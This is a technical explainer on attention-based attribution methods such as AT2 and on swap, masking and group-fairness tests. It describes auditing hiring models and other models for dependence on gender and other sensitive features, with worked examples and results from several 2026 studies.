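Suppose a model reads "Dear panel, I repair engines" and answers that the applicant is a mechanic. The prompt has two sources, and the model has two attention heads. The last column shows how much removing each source lowers the log-odds of the answer.

| Source | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dear panel" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.0 |
| "I repair engines" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 2.0 |

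Averaging the heads picks the greeting, because head 1 uses it as an attention sink. To match the measured drops, the coefficients have to satisfy

$$0.9\,\theta_1 + 0.3\,\theta_2 = 0, \qquad 0.1\,\theta_1 + 0.7\,\theta_2 = 2$$

and the solution is $\theta_1 = -1$ and $\theta_2 = 3$. Attention from head 1 now counts slightly against a source.

With two heads and two sources, an exact fit is always possible here, so the coefficients must be tested on a new prompt. For "Good morning, I bake bread", suppose head 1 gives the two parts weights of 0.85 and 0.15, and head 2 gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The average weight is again higher for the greeting, at 0.55 against 0.45. The fitted coefficients predict −0.10 for the greeting and 2.10 for the rest, which an auditor can check by removing each part.

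AT2's scores predict which removals matter more, but not how large the change will be. This is because its training rewards only correlation, which would stay the same if every coefficient were multiplied by ten. A developer would have to add a rescaling step to meet the agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues, which requires the predicted size to be right within a tolerance.

### How AT2 performed

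Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news articles and answered questions from documents, and the sources were parts of those texts. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the sources included parts of that reasoning.

The evaluation used two metrics. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random ablations. The top-5 drop is how much the response's log-probability falls when the five highest-scoring sources are removed.

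AT2 consistently beat gradients and a plain average of attention over all heads. It did about as well as linear models fitted separately to each prompt using many ablations. Plain averaging did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. When that model stated the length of a player's shortest field goal, the average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 gave higher scores to tokens related to the answer. AT2's largest coefficients for Phi-3.5-mini were mostly in the middle layers, which may be why weighting all layers equally worked so poorly. For the other two models, the largest coefficients were spread more evenly across layers.

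Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested whether AT2 could improve the model's answers, a measure of success that doesn't depend on ablation. They used Hotpot QA, in which each question requires two passages that are mixed in with irrelevant ones. When they kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest and asked the model again, its answers improved more than when they chose passages by average attention or by a separate linear model using 32 ablations.

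The AT2 paper describes two limits of the method. First, AT2 gives each source one score, so it can't represent interactions between sources. Second, the model uses attention to compute the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, although only one of them appears in the response.

### Blocking attention as a form of ablation

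AT2 blocks attention to a source's tokens in every head and layer instead of deleting them, so that the rest of the text keeps its positions. In each head, softmax then rescales the attention weights on the other tokens so that they still sum to one.

Blocking attention to a source position in every layer stops its information before it can reach other positions. If the block covers only one layer, other positions may already hold that information. In "She repairs engines", blocking attention to "She" changes the weights on the other two words from 0.114 and 0.844 to 0.119 and 0.881. The score rises only from 0.71 to 0.72, whereas replacing "She" with "He" raises it to 0.85.

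*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) measures how much is missed by removing attention to a step in only one layer. The paper examines which earlier steps in a model's written reasoning affected each later step. Its main method deletes one step at a time and reruns the model. A second method, which takes less compute, sets the attention weights on a step to zero in a single transformer block and sends the result to the output, skipping any later blocks.

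Wei and colleagues compared deletion with the one-block method by deleting the steps that each ranked highest and measuring how far the log-probability of later text fell. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, deletion scored 231 and the one-block method 107 for one Llama-based model. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 167 and 58. The comparison somewhat favours deletion, because the score is itself measured by deleting steps. But Wei and colleagues point out a real gap in the one-block method, which ignores how removing a step would change the key and value vectors of the steps after it.

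The Thought Anchors method can suppress all attention to a sentence and then measure how the model's predictions change in each later sentence. An auditor who receives "attention blocking" results should ask which layers the block covered.

The effect of removing a word also depends on whether the model recomputes its attention weights for the remaining words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, test with both recomputed and frozen weights, because freezing the weights leaves out any shift of attention to other words. Jain and Wallace's gradients, which also used frozen weights, left out the same shift.

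### The same method for images

In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to models that reason at length about an image. They used a separate vision model to divide the image into typically 16 to 128 regions, such as objects or blocks of text. They blocked attention to random sets of regions and fit one coefficient per head, again with 2,000 examples and 32 ablations per example. Training took about four and a half hours on one GPU.

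The table shows average results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking over five types of task. Token activation maps are a method based on the model's internal activations.

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
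| Fitted coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Random scores have an LDS of 0.31 rather than zero, probably because they are all positive and so correctly predict that removing more of the image does more harm. Average attention is only 0.09 better. The same attention weights, with fitted coefficients, do as well as methods that take around a hundred times as long. On the other three models, fitted coefficients had an average LDS of 0.70, and average attention had 0.40 or 0.41.

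### Comparing attention with random words

Most heatmaps come without fitted coefficients, so it is worth knowing how plain averages perform in current language models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested attention, averaged over all layers and heads, and gradients on seven models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation scored highest, removed or replaced the others, and calculated how much of the prediction survived:

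$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction. Basu and Chakraborty repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets that it beats, so a useless explanation should have a win rate of about 50%. They call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%.

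They either deleted the other 80% of the tokens or used infill, which replaces them with tokens from other texts after filtering out words that suggest a particular label. In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty input 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72 with deletion and 0.61 with infill. Retention is therefore 79% with deletion and 39% with infill, and the win rates are 92% and 68%.

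These are the win rates for attention with deletion, in per cent:

| Dataset | GPT-2 | LFM2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 60.6 | 45.4 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 68.4 | 57.5 | 62.2 |
| IMDB | 44.0 | 50.3 | 71.3 | 52.5 | 94.9 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
| e-SNLI | 64.0 | 66.6 | 86.4 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 71.1 | 63.7 |
| AG News | 70.8 | 57.0 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 62.2 | 51.7 | 49.4 |

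Attention did worse than random words in four of these 28 cases. Gradients did worse than random words in 14, often because they gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. But gradients also had the best result, 97.2% for Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which people have marked the important words.

The method of removal can reverse the ranking of attention and gradients. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention narrowly beat gradients with deletion, with win rates of 86.4% and 83.7%, but with infill attention fell to 42.6% while gradients stayed at 83.4%. Switching between deletion and infill moved attention's win rate across a threshold of 55% in five of the 28 cases. The two methods typically differed little on short texts, but infill usually gave the higher win rate on IMDB's long reviews. Attention's win rate also depended on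 the wording of the prompt, ranging from 43% to 73% on SST-2 across five ways of asking GPT-2 for the sentiment of a sentence.

For three models on e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty also measured how much the highest-scoring tokens overlapped with the words people had marked. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak correlation, but the result does not support judging a heatmap by whether its highlighted words look sensible.

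A high win rate means that the top fifth of the words by attention weight preserve the prediction better than a random fifth. It doesn't answer the main question of a gender audit, which is whether the score depends on the pronouns, because pronouns outside the top fifth may still affect the score.

Comparisons with random baselines can mislead if the explanations keep different numbers of words. Huang and Chan found this problem in an existing test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores got 0.132 for preserving the output and last-layer attention got 0.052. But the random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention kept 17.

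When Huang and Chan made every method keep the same expected share of words, attention beat random scores at preserving the output on both models. But it was only about as good as random scores at finding words whose removal changes the output (0.77 against 0.78 on one model, 0.51 against 0.50 on the other). Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained.

### Attention in models of single cells

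Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells. Their tokens represent genes, and some biologists read a high attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested attention weights against experiments in which biologists suppressed one gene in living cells and recorded which others changed. The comparison shows whether attention predicts the biological effects of intervening on cells, which is different from predicting the model's response to an ablation.

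Attention weights in early layers reflected which proteins interact, and those in late layers reflected known regulation between genes. To test how well the weights predicted which genes changed, Kendiukhov used AUROC, the probability that a gene that changed receives a higher score than one that didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor of which genes change | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention, layer 13 | 0.704 |
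| Correlation between the two genes' activity | 0.703 |
| Variance of the target gene's activity | 0.881 |
| Variance, mean activity and dropout rate together | 0.895 |

The dropout rate is roughly how often a measurement misses the gene. Across 559,720 gene pairs, adding attention to the three simple statistics changed the AUROC by −0.0004. Some genes vary a lot and change in many experiments, whichever gene the biologists suppress. Variance therefore predicts the effects of suppression better than attention does. In a second cell type, attention predicted better than correlation (AUROC 0.747 versus 0.658), but variance alone reached 0.866.

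Kendiukhov also removed the heads whose weights best matched known regulation. Removing the top 50 made no significant difference, while removing 20 random heads lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.697. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the starting AUROC of 0.704 comes from attention in layer 13, and removing heads in later layers can't change that layer's weights. If Kendiukhov computed every AUROC from layer 13, that would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the result exactly the same.

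The failure may come from what the models have learned rather than from using attention to interpret them. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined the internal vectors of the same two models and found much information about which genes are active together, but little about which genes control others.

Comparing attention weights with simple statistics is also useful outside biology. If an attention heatmap seems to predict which words matter in job applications, an auditor should check whether word frequency or position in the text predicts it equally well.

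### Whether the credit belongs to attention

One could object that AT2 still doesn't show that attention explains a model's behavior. Its scores are credible only because they match the results of ablations, so the explanation comes from the ablations, and attention is a way to approximate their results with less computation.

This seems right about what the scores mean. Attention weights don't measure influence until the coefficients have been fitted, and with a negative coefficient, more attention to a word even lowers its predicted influence. But the success of the fit still shows that the weights hold information about influence, because otherwise no set of coefficients would predict ablations on prompts outside the training set. The results are consistent with the earlier evidence that raw weights are poor guides, and they also indicate that much of the missing information is in how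 the heads differ.

Training AT2 takes as much computation as ablating 2,000 texts at 32 ablations each, so it saves computation only when an audit covers more texts than that. Auditors who need only a few hundred texts can run the ablations directly.

AT2 learns from ablations, so it also inherits their faults. Like leave-one-out, it relies on texts unlike those the model normally processes, in this case with about half their content missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define ablation the same way in training and in scoring, so their results don't show how well AT2 would predict the effect of replacing words. The ICE results are a reason to test that separately.

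Random ablations handle repeated information better than leave-one-out does, but not well enough for gender. Suppose a biography mentions gender five times and any one mention is enough for the model. If each mention is removed independently with probability $1/2$, a given mention makes a difference only when the other four are gone, which happens $1/16$ of the time. A linear model fitted to these ablations would therefore give each mention $1/16$ of the full effect, and would predict only $5/16$ of the true effect of removing all five.

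### New data and retrained models

For text, the coefficients seem to transfer well across tasks. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a version of AT2 trained on a general collection of instructions performed similarly to one trained on the type of task being tested.

The evidence for images is more mixed. Kang and colleagues trained coefficients on one type of task and tested them on the others. LDS was between 0.70 and 0.74 on the same type and between 0.53 and 0.65 on a different one. They describe this as keeping 75% to 90% of the performance for most pairs, but random scores already reach an LDS of about 0.3. On documents, coefficients trained on mathematics problems reached 0.54, compared with 0.70 for those trained on documents and 0.32 for random scores. The transferred coefficients therefore kept only 58% of the advantage over random scores. Training on a mixture of all five types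 restored the full performance.

The predictions also became less accurate when the model was heading for a wrong answer, starting about a fifth of the way through its reasoning. This makes the scores least reliable in the cases that auditors most want to understand. Kang and colleagues treat the drop in accuracy as an early sign of failure, but it may also have occurred because they trained the coefficients only on examples that the model answered correctly.

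Coefficients fitted to a model may stop working after the model is fine-tuned. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted new coefficients for each model and didn't test whether the old ones still work after more training. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results give a reason to doubt that they do, because their adversarial training produced a model with very different attention but nearly the same predictions. If a developer retrains a hiring model so that less attention falls on "she", the old coefficients may predict a smaller effect from removing the word even if the actual effect hasn't changed.

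A developer can check for this by setting aside a few hundred applications and running real ablations on them after every update. Some of these ablations should remove all the gendered words together, because a good average over thousands of ordinary words can hide large errors on a few pronouns. Even accurate scores would predict only the effect of removing "she". A model could respond the same way to the removal of "she" as to the removal of "he" and still score the two versions of the application differently.

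## Measuring dependence on a sensitive feature directly

An auditor can test whether a hiring model depends on gender without using attention weights, by changing the gender in an application and running the model again. This swap test follows directly from the definition of dependence. Three other common tests measure different things.

| Test | What the auditor does | What the result measures | What it can miss |
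|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Replaces the feature's value and reruns the model | Dependence on the feature as the input states it | Proxies left unchanged |
| Masking | Blanks out the feature and reruns the same model | The effect of removing the information | Differences between one value and another |
| Retraining | Trains a new model on data without the feature | Whether the task needs the feature | What the original model does |
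| Group comparison | Compares outcomes for real men and women | Differences in outcome from all causes | Which feature produced the difference |

### Choosing what to swap

An auditor can change the gender in a form by editing one entry, but changing it in a biography means changing the pronouns, title and first name together. De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped the pronouns and titles in their test biographies and deleted the first names. The predicted occupation changed for 4.6% of biographies with their attention network, 5.5% with a classifier that records only which words occur, and 12.2% with one that averages word vectors. Some of these changes may come from deleting the first names, which were still in the original versions.

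An auditor can also change more than the sensitive feature. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five language models to estimate a salary, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions had a higher average estimate for every model in both roles, by 1% to 2.8%. But the versions also differed in wording, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. Using 300 résumés and four of the models, Keita and colleagues tested the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male wording raised the estimate for all four models in both roles. The male name, title and pronouns raised it for three models in the recruiter role and one in the expert role. Such wording is a proxy for gender, and an audit should report its effect separately.

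Names also suggest class and ethnicity, so a result from one pair of names may not be due to gender. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each of eight groups and keeps the surname the same in the male and female versions. Swapping one woman's name for another's also helps, because it shows how much any change of name affects the model's output.

Age is harder to swap. If the auditor changes a stated age from 28 to 58 but leaves the graduation year alone, the résumé becomes inconsistent. If the dates change too, the applicant may appear to have 30 more years of experience. No version is neutral, so the auditor has to report which one the test used.

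### A worked example

Suppose four applicants receive these scores before and after a gender swap, and the employer interviews anyone who scores at least 0.60.

| Applicant | Original score | Score after swap | Absolute change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.07 | Interview → reject |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | Reject both times |
| C | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.11 | Interview both times |
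| D | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | Reject both times |

If $f(x_i)$ is the original score and $f(x_i')$ the score after the swap, the mean absolute change is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |f(x_i) - f(x_i')| = \frac{0.07 + 0 + 0.11 + 0.02}{4} = 0.05$$

The flip rate, the share of decisions that change, is one in four. Applicant C has the largest change in score but barely keeps the interview. If the rule required a score *above* 0.60, the flip rate would double. An audit should therefore report both the change in score and the flip rate, and should give the flip rate at more than one threshold if the employer might change the threshold.

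Signed averages can hide these effects. If A and D are women and C is a man, each person's score as a woman minus their score as a man is +0.07 for A, 0 for B, −0.11 for C and +0.02 for D, with a mean of −0.005. This average alone would suggest that gender hardly matters, though gender changed three of the four scores. The signed average shows whether the model favours one gender overall, but it can't establish that the model ignores gender.

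### Separating the swap from random variation

Language models can give different outputs for the same input. If rerunning an unchanged application changes its score by 0.05 on average, the result above is not evidence of dependence. The auditor should rerun some applications unchanged and compare the variation in their scores with the variation from changing the sensitive feature.

This comparison can overstate a feature's effect when there are more than two groups, because the spread of several random numbers is normally wider than the gap between two. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, gave each profile six names, one for each combination of two genders and three ethnic groups, and took the highest score minus the lowest. In an early draft, they found that this spread was about 2.4 times the difference between two identical runs and read that as substantial bias.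 For normally distributed noise, the ratio is 2.25 even if the names have no effect. The remedy is to compare the spread across six names with the spread across six identical runs.

### How far a finding of no dependence reaches

If the true flip rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no flips among $n$ randomly chosen applicants is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the largest plausible flip rate when no flips are seen. That rate is 53% with four applicants, 3% with 100, and 1% with 300, which would still be 100 people in a pool of 10,000.

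Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, show how to report such limits. They gave five language models applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care that were identical except for names suggesting different genders and ethnic groups. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. They then calculated that, for hiring scores from 1 to 5, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.064 points between Black and White names. When the models ranked four candidates, the equivalent difference was 0.25 positions, so the first null result was weak evidence that the names had no effect on ranking. After adding 12,000 ranked places, they could rule out a penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 positions.

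They also planted artificial disparities in some of the rankings to test their analysis. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it couldn't distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. These figures are differences between group averages, so individual effects in opposite directions could cancel out.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that a model given identical applications side by side under different names ranked them equal every time, as it did when the applications differed only in a hobby. Such ties reveal nothing about the model's preferences, so a swap test should run each version separately. In another part of the study, a change in the prompt's wording seemed to lower scores for Black names by 0.32 points, but Vohra and Ravikiran noticed that those names had been paired with weaker applications. On the same applications, the effect was −0.01 points.

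### A name-swap audit of hiring decisions

Gao, Jiang and Yan ran one of the largest swap tests in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of fictitious applicants for each. In the gender test, the two profiles in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a man's name and the other a woman's. They ran each pair with Black names and with White names, making 48,048 pairs per model. Each model saw one profile at a time and answered only yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

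Pairs in which the man and the woman get the same answer don't affect the gap in interview rates between men and women. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the man gets an interview, $c$ the number in which only the woman does, and $N$ the total number of pairs, the gap is $(b-c)/N$. The last column shows the flip rate, $(b+c)/N$, which includes both kinds of disagreement.

| Model | Only the man | Only the woman | Gap, men minus women (percentage points) | Flip rate |
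|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,750 | 827 | +1.92 | 5.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,137 | 3,926 | −5.80 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 597 | 1,484 | −1.85 | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,097 | 3,503 | −0.84 | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 819 | 1,016 | −0.41 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 834 | 1,087 | −0.53 | 4.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 1,873 | 1,886 | −0.03 | 7.8% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,681 | 2,008 | −0.68 | 7.7% |
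| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1,991 | 3,008 | −2.12 | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1,200 | 1,502 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1,738 | 1,684 | +0.11 | 7.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 499 | 586 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1,208 | 1,531 | −0.67 | 5.7% |

Gao and colleagues use McNemar's statistic, $(|b-c|-1)^2/(b+c)$, to test whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance. For Gemini-2.5-flash it is $12^2/3759 = 0.04$, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the gap between $b$ and $c$ shows no significant preference for men or women. Yet the model's decision changed with the name in 3,759 pairs. This is more often than for GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model that significantly favours men.

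It is unclear how many of those changes are due to gender. The study did not test replacing one man's name with another's, and it treats the models as deterministic at their lowest randomness setting, although Vohra and Ravikiran warn that this is not guaranteed. GPT-oss-120b output "yes" for 45% of profiles in this test but 13% in the parallel test of race, so something besides the names probably differed between the two tests.

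In the race test, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. The thirteen later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, though the older generation includes only one model.

Other audits agree only in part. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) reports significantly higher hiring ratings for women in 8 of 18 models and for Black applicants in 15, without correcting for the number of tests. Keita and colleagues cite two audits from 2025. In one, a GPT model gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. The other found gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. The direction of the gender gap can differ even within one model. GPT-4o-mini offered women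 more interviews in the audit by Gao and colleagues, but estimated higher salaries for the male versions in the one by Keita and colleagues. Differences in wording between the two audits' résumés may explain part of this, but an employer should still test the output it will use.

### Masking and retraining

Masking can give a different result from swapping. Suppose a model scores an application 0.60 with "she", 0.60 with "he" and 0.45 with a blank. Masking lowers the score by 0.15, even though the applicant's gender makes no difference. The score may drop because the blank, like other deletions, creates an input unlike anything in the training data.

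Masking is more useful for finding the source of a difference between groups. If the auditor gives every applicant the same gender entry and the model still approves fewer women, the remaining gap must come from something else in the applications. The auditor can avoid blank entries by setting every one to "female".

A model can use a feature that it doesn't need, so retraining without the feature shows only whether a developer could do without it. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles and retrained their classifiers, accuracy stayed about the same. But the swap test had already changed thousands of the original classifiers' predictions, which showed that they used gender.

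### Comparing outcomes between groups

Group fairness measures compare a model's decisions for the people who actually belong to each group. Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, use three. For two groups $a$ and $b$, with $\hat y$ the decision and $y$ the correct answer, they are

$$\text{statistical parity difference} = |P(\hat y = 1 \mid a) - P(\hat y = 1 \mid b)|$$

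$$\text{equal opportunity difference} = |P(\hat y = 1 \mid a, y = 1) - P(\hat y = 1 \mid b, y = 1)|$$

$$\text{equalised odds difference} = \max_{y \in \{0,1\}} |P(\hat y = 1 \mid a, y) - P(\hat y = 1 \mid b, y)|$$

The same decisions can look equal or unequal depending on the measure. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are qualified. The model approves 40 qualified and 10 unqualified men, and 24 qualified and 6 unqualified women. The approval rates are 50% for men and 30% for women, so the statistical parity difference is 0.20. Among qualified people, both rates are 80%, so the equal opportunity difference is zero. Among unqualified people, the rates are 10 in 50 for men and 6 in 70 for women, so the equalised odds difference is 0.11.

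### Tracing a group difference to a proxy

Mehrabi and colleagues combine a group measure with an intervention on attention weights. Their model for tables turns each column $k$ into a vector $e_k$, computes one attention weight per column, and passes the weighted sum to a small classifier:

$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\big(w^\top \tanh(E)\big), \qquad r = \tanh\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k e_k\Big)$$

Here $E$ holds all the column vectors and $w$ is learned. To test a column, they set its attention weight to zero for every person, run the rest of the model, and subtract the new statistical parity difference from the old one. A positive result means the column contributed to the gap.

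They checked the method on two synthetic datasets, each with a sensitive feature $f_1$, a useful feature $f_2$ and a column of random noise $f_3$. In both, $f_2$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that $f_1 = 1$ | 90% for everyone | 90% if $f_2 = 1$, 10% if $f_2 = 0$ |
| Chance that $y = 1$ | 90% if $f_2 = 1$, 10% if $f_2 = 0$ | 70% if $f_2 = 1$, 30% if $f_2 = 0$ |
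| Zeroing $f_1$ | Smaller gap between groups | Little change |
| Zeroing $f_2$ | Much lower accuracy, larger gap | Much lower accuracy, much smaller gap |
| Zeroing $f_3$ | Almost no change | Not described |

In the first dataset, $f_1$ has nothing to do with the right answer. The model used it anyway, probably because only a tenth of the people have $f_1 = 0$, so a few chance patterns among them can mislead it.

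In the second dataset, $f_2$ is a proxy for the sensitive feature, $f_1$. A classifier that approves exactly the people with $f_2 = 1$ doesn't depend on $f_1$, because swapping $f_1$ never changes its output. But it approves 90% of one group and 10% of the other, a statistical parity difference of 0.80. Retraining without $f_1$ would leave this difference unchanged, while retraining without $f_2$ would raise it to 1, because the best remaining predictor is $f_1$ itself, which is right 66% of the time. Zeroing $f_2$ in the trained model reduces the difference because that model has learned to use little else.

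Zeroing a weight is more informative here than in a BiLSTM or a transformer. No encoder mixes the columns before the attention step and no residual connection bypasses it, so column $k$'s vector reaches the classifier only through $\alpha_k$. But in "She repairs engines", the hidden state at "engines" kept the information from "She" regardless of the pronoun's weight.

A column can still affect the output in one way after its attention weight is set to zero. Softmax included that column's score in the denominator when it computed the other weights, and the published algorithm doesn't rescale them afterward. Suppose gender has a score of 0 for women and 1 for men, and the only other column has a score of 0. The other column's weight is then 0.50 for women and 0.27 for men, even after the weight on gender is set to zero. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one would remove this effect.

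Removing names from real applications leaves many proxies for the sensitive feature. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 language models on anonymised résumés that contained subtle cultural markers. The models ranked eight demographic groups in similar orders, with an agreement of 0.42 to 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings.

### Attention and masking evidence in an occupation classifier

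De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for proxies for gender in two ways, and the evidence from attention is the weaker. They first trained a network to predict gender from biographies scrubbed of names, pronouns and titles. The words that received the most attention in total were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". They then compared two occupation classifiers, one trained on the full biographies and one on the scrubbed ones. The classifier trained on scrubbed biographies gave "women" larger attention weights in every occupation, and they took this as a sign that it used the word as a proxy for gender.

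They didn't remove or replace "women" to see whether the predictions changed. The word may also describe the job, as in "women's health". Their appendix gives another reason for caution. When they ran the classifier trained without pronouns on full biographies, it gave "she" much more attention than the other classifier did, although the word was absent from its training data. They attribute this to the pretrained word vectors. A swap test on that classifier could test whether its predictions depended on "she".

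The evidence from scrubbing and retraining is firmer but less specific. A network could still predict gender from the scrubbed text with 68.2% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Before scrubbing, the word-count classifier correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones, and large gaps between the sexes remained in some occupations afterwards. Across occupations, the correlation between the attention network's gender gap and the share of women was 0.82 before scrubbing and 0.74 afterwards. These results don't show which words were responsible.

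Mehrabi and colleagues used the biographies of nurses and dentists to compare scrubbing with their own method. Their method trains a model on the full text and then reduces its attention to gendered words. The gaps in the table are equal opportunity differences.

| Method | Gap for dentists | Gap for nurses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.047 | 0.191 | 95.8% |
| Scrubbing, then training | 0.038 | 0.062 | 94.6% |
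| Training, then reducing attention | 0.020 | 0.025 | 95.1% |

One plausible reason for the difference is that a model trained on scrubbed text learns to use other clues to gender, while a model trained on the full text can rely on the pronouns and loses that information when their weight drops. The standard deviations are around 0.02, so the results for dentists are too noisy to rank the methods. The comparison also did not include a swap test of the corrected model.

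### Heatmaps of faces

Gender in a photograph has no single column or word to swap, which makes heatmaps more tempting. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, measure how far a classifier's heatmap for one attribute, such as blond hair, overlaps with its heatmap for "male". Despite the name, these are Grad-CAM maps of convolutional networks, not attention weights. After scaling two maps $m$ and $m'$ to sum to one, the score is

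$$\frac{\sum_i m_i m'_i}{\sum_i \big(\tfrac{m_i + m'_i}{2}\big)^2}$$

Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0. Values in between are hard to interpret. For example, if an image had only two regions, and one map put 80% of its weight on the first while the other put 80% on the second, the score would be $0.32/0.5 = 0.64$.

As a check, Serianni and colleagues used pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. When they raised the share of birds on the matching background from 50% to 100% in training, the overlap between the heatmap and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and the lowest accuracy on any group of images fell from 0.81 to 0.21. Overlap and accuracy fell together, but not in proportion, contrary to what the paper suggests.

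On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the "blond hair" map scored 0.72 against "male" and the "wavy hair" map 0.65, although the two attributes were similarly correlated with gender. Changing that correlation in the training data altered the score for wavy hair but not for blond hair. Serianni and colleagues suggest that some unlabelled feature links blond hair with gender.

Their result for glasses shows why overlap isn't the same as dependence. "Eyeglasses" scored 0.86, but when they trained a gender classifier only on people wearing glasses, its heatmap moved from the eyes to the mouth. They conclude that the two classifiers had used different features in the same place. A heatmap shows which part of an image matters to a classifier, but not whether the classifier uses the shape, colour or texture there.

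To confirm the finding about blond hair, an auditor would edit the features that signal gender in each photograph, leave the hair alone, and record the change in the "blond hair" score. Editing only the hair and recording the change in the "male" score would test whether that score depends on hair. Edits to parts of the face that don't signal gender would serve as a baseline, since editing tools leave traces of their own.

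### Testing the auditor on planted dependence

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automate this kind of experiment and test their method on models whose dependences are known. They built 130 image recognition models, each with a planted dependence of one of 18 types, including colour, background, gender and age. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector for the planted attribute. For example, one model lowers its score for an apron if the second detector finds no woman wearing it. Other models reverse the stereotype and respond more strongly to an apron on a man.

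An AI agent then investigates each model without knowing what was planted in it. The agent generates and edits images, records the model's scores, proposes an explanation and tests it on new images that should score high or low if the explanation is right. If the scores don't fit the explanation, the agent starts again. In comparisons with three simpler methods, a language model acting as judge chose the agent's explanation about 60% of the time when the dependence was strong, where 50% would mean no preference. The agent did less well on the models with reversed stereotypes, perhaps because it tends to look for familiar biases.

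Ten additional models had two planted attributes. The agent found both in four of five cases when a high score required both, but in one of five when either was enough. An auditor who stops at the first gendered cue in a biography will likewise miss any others.

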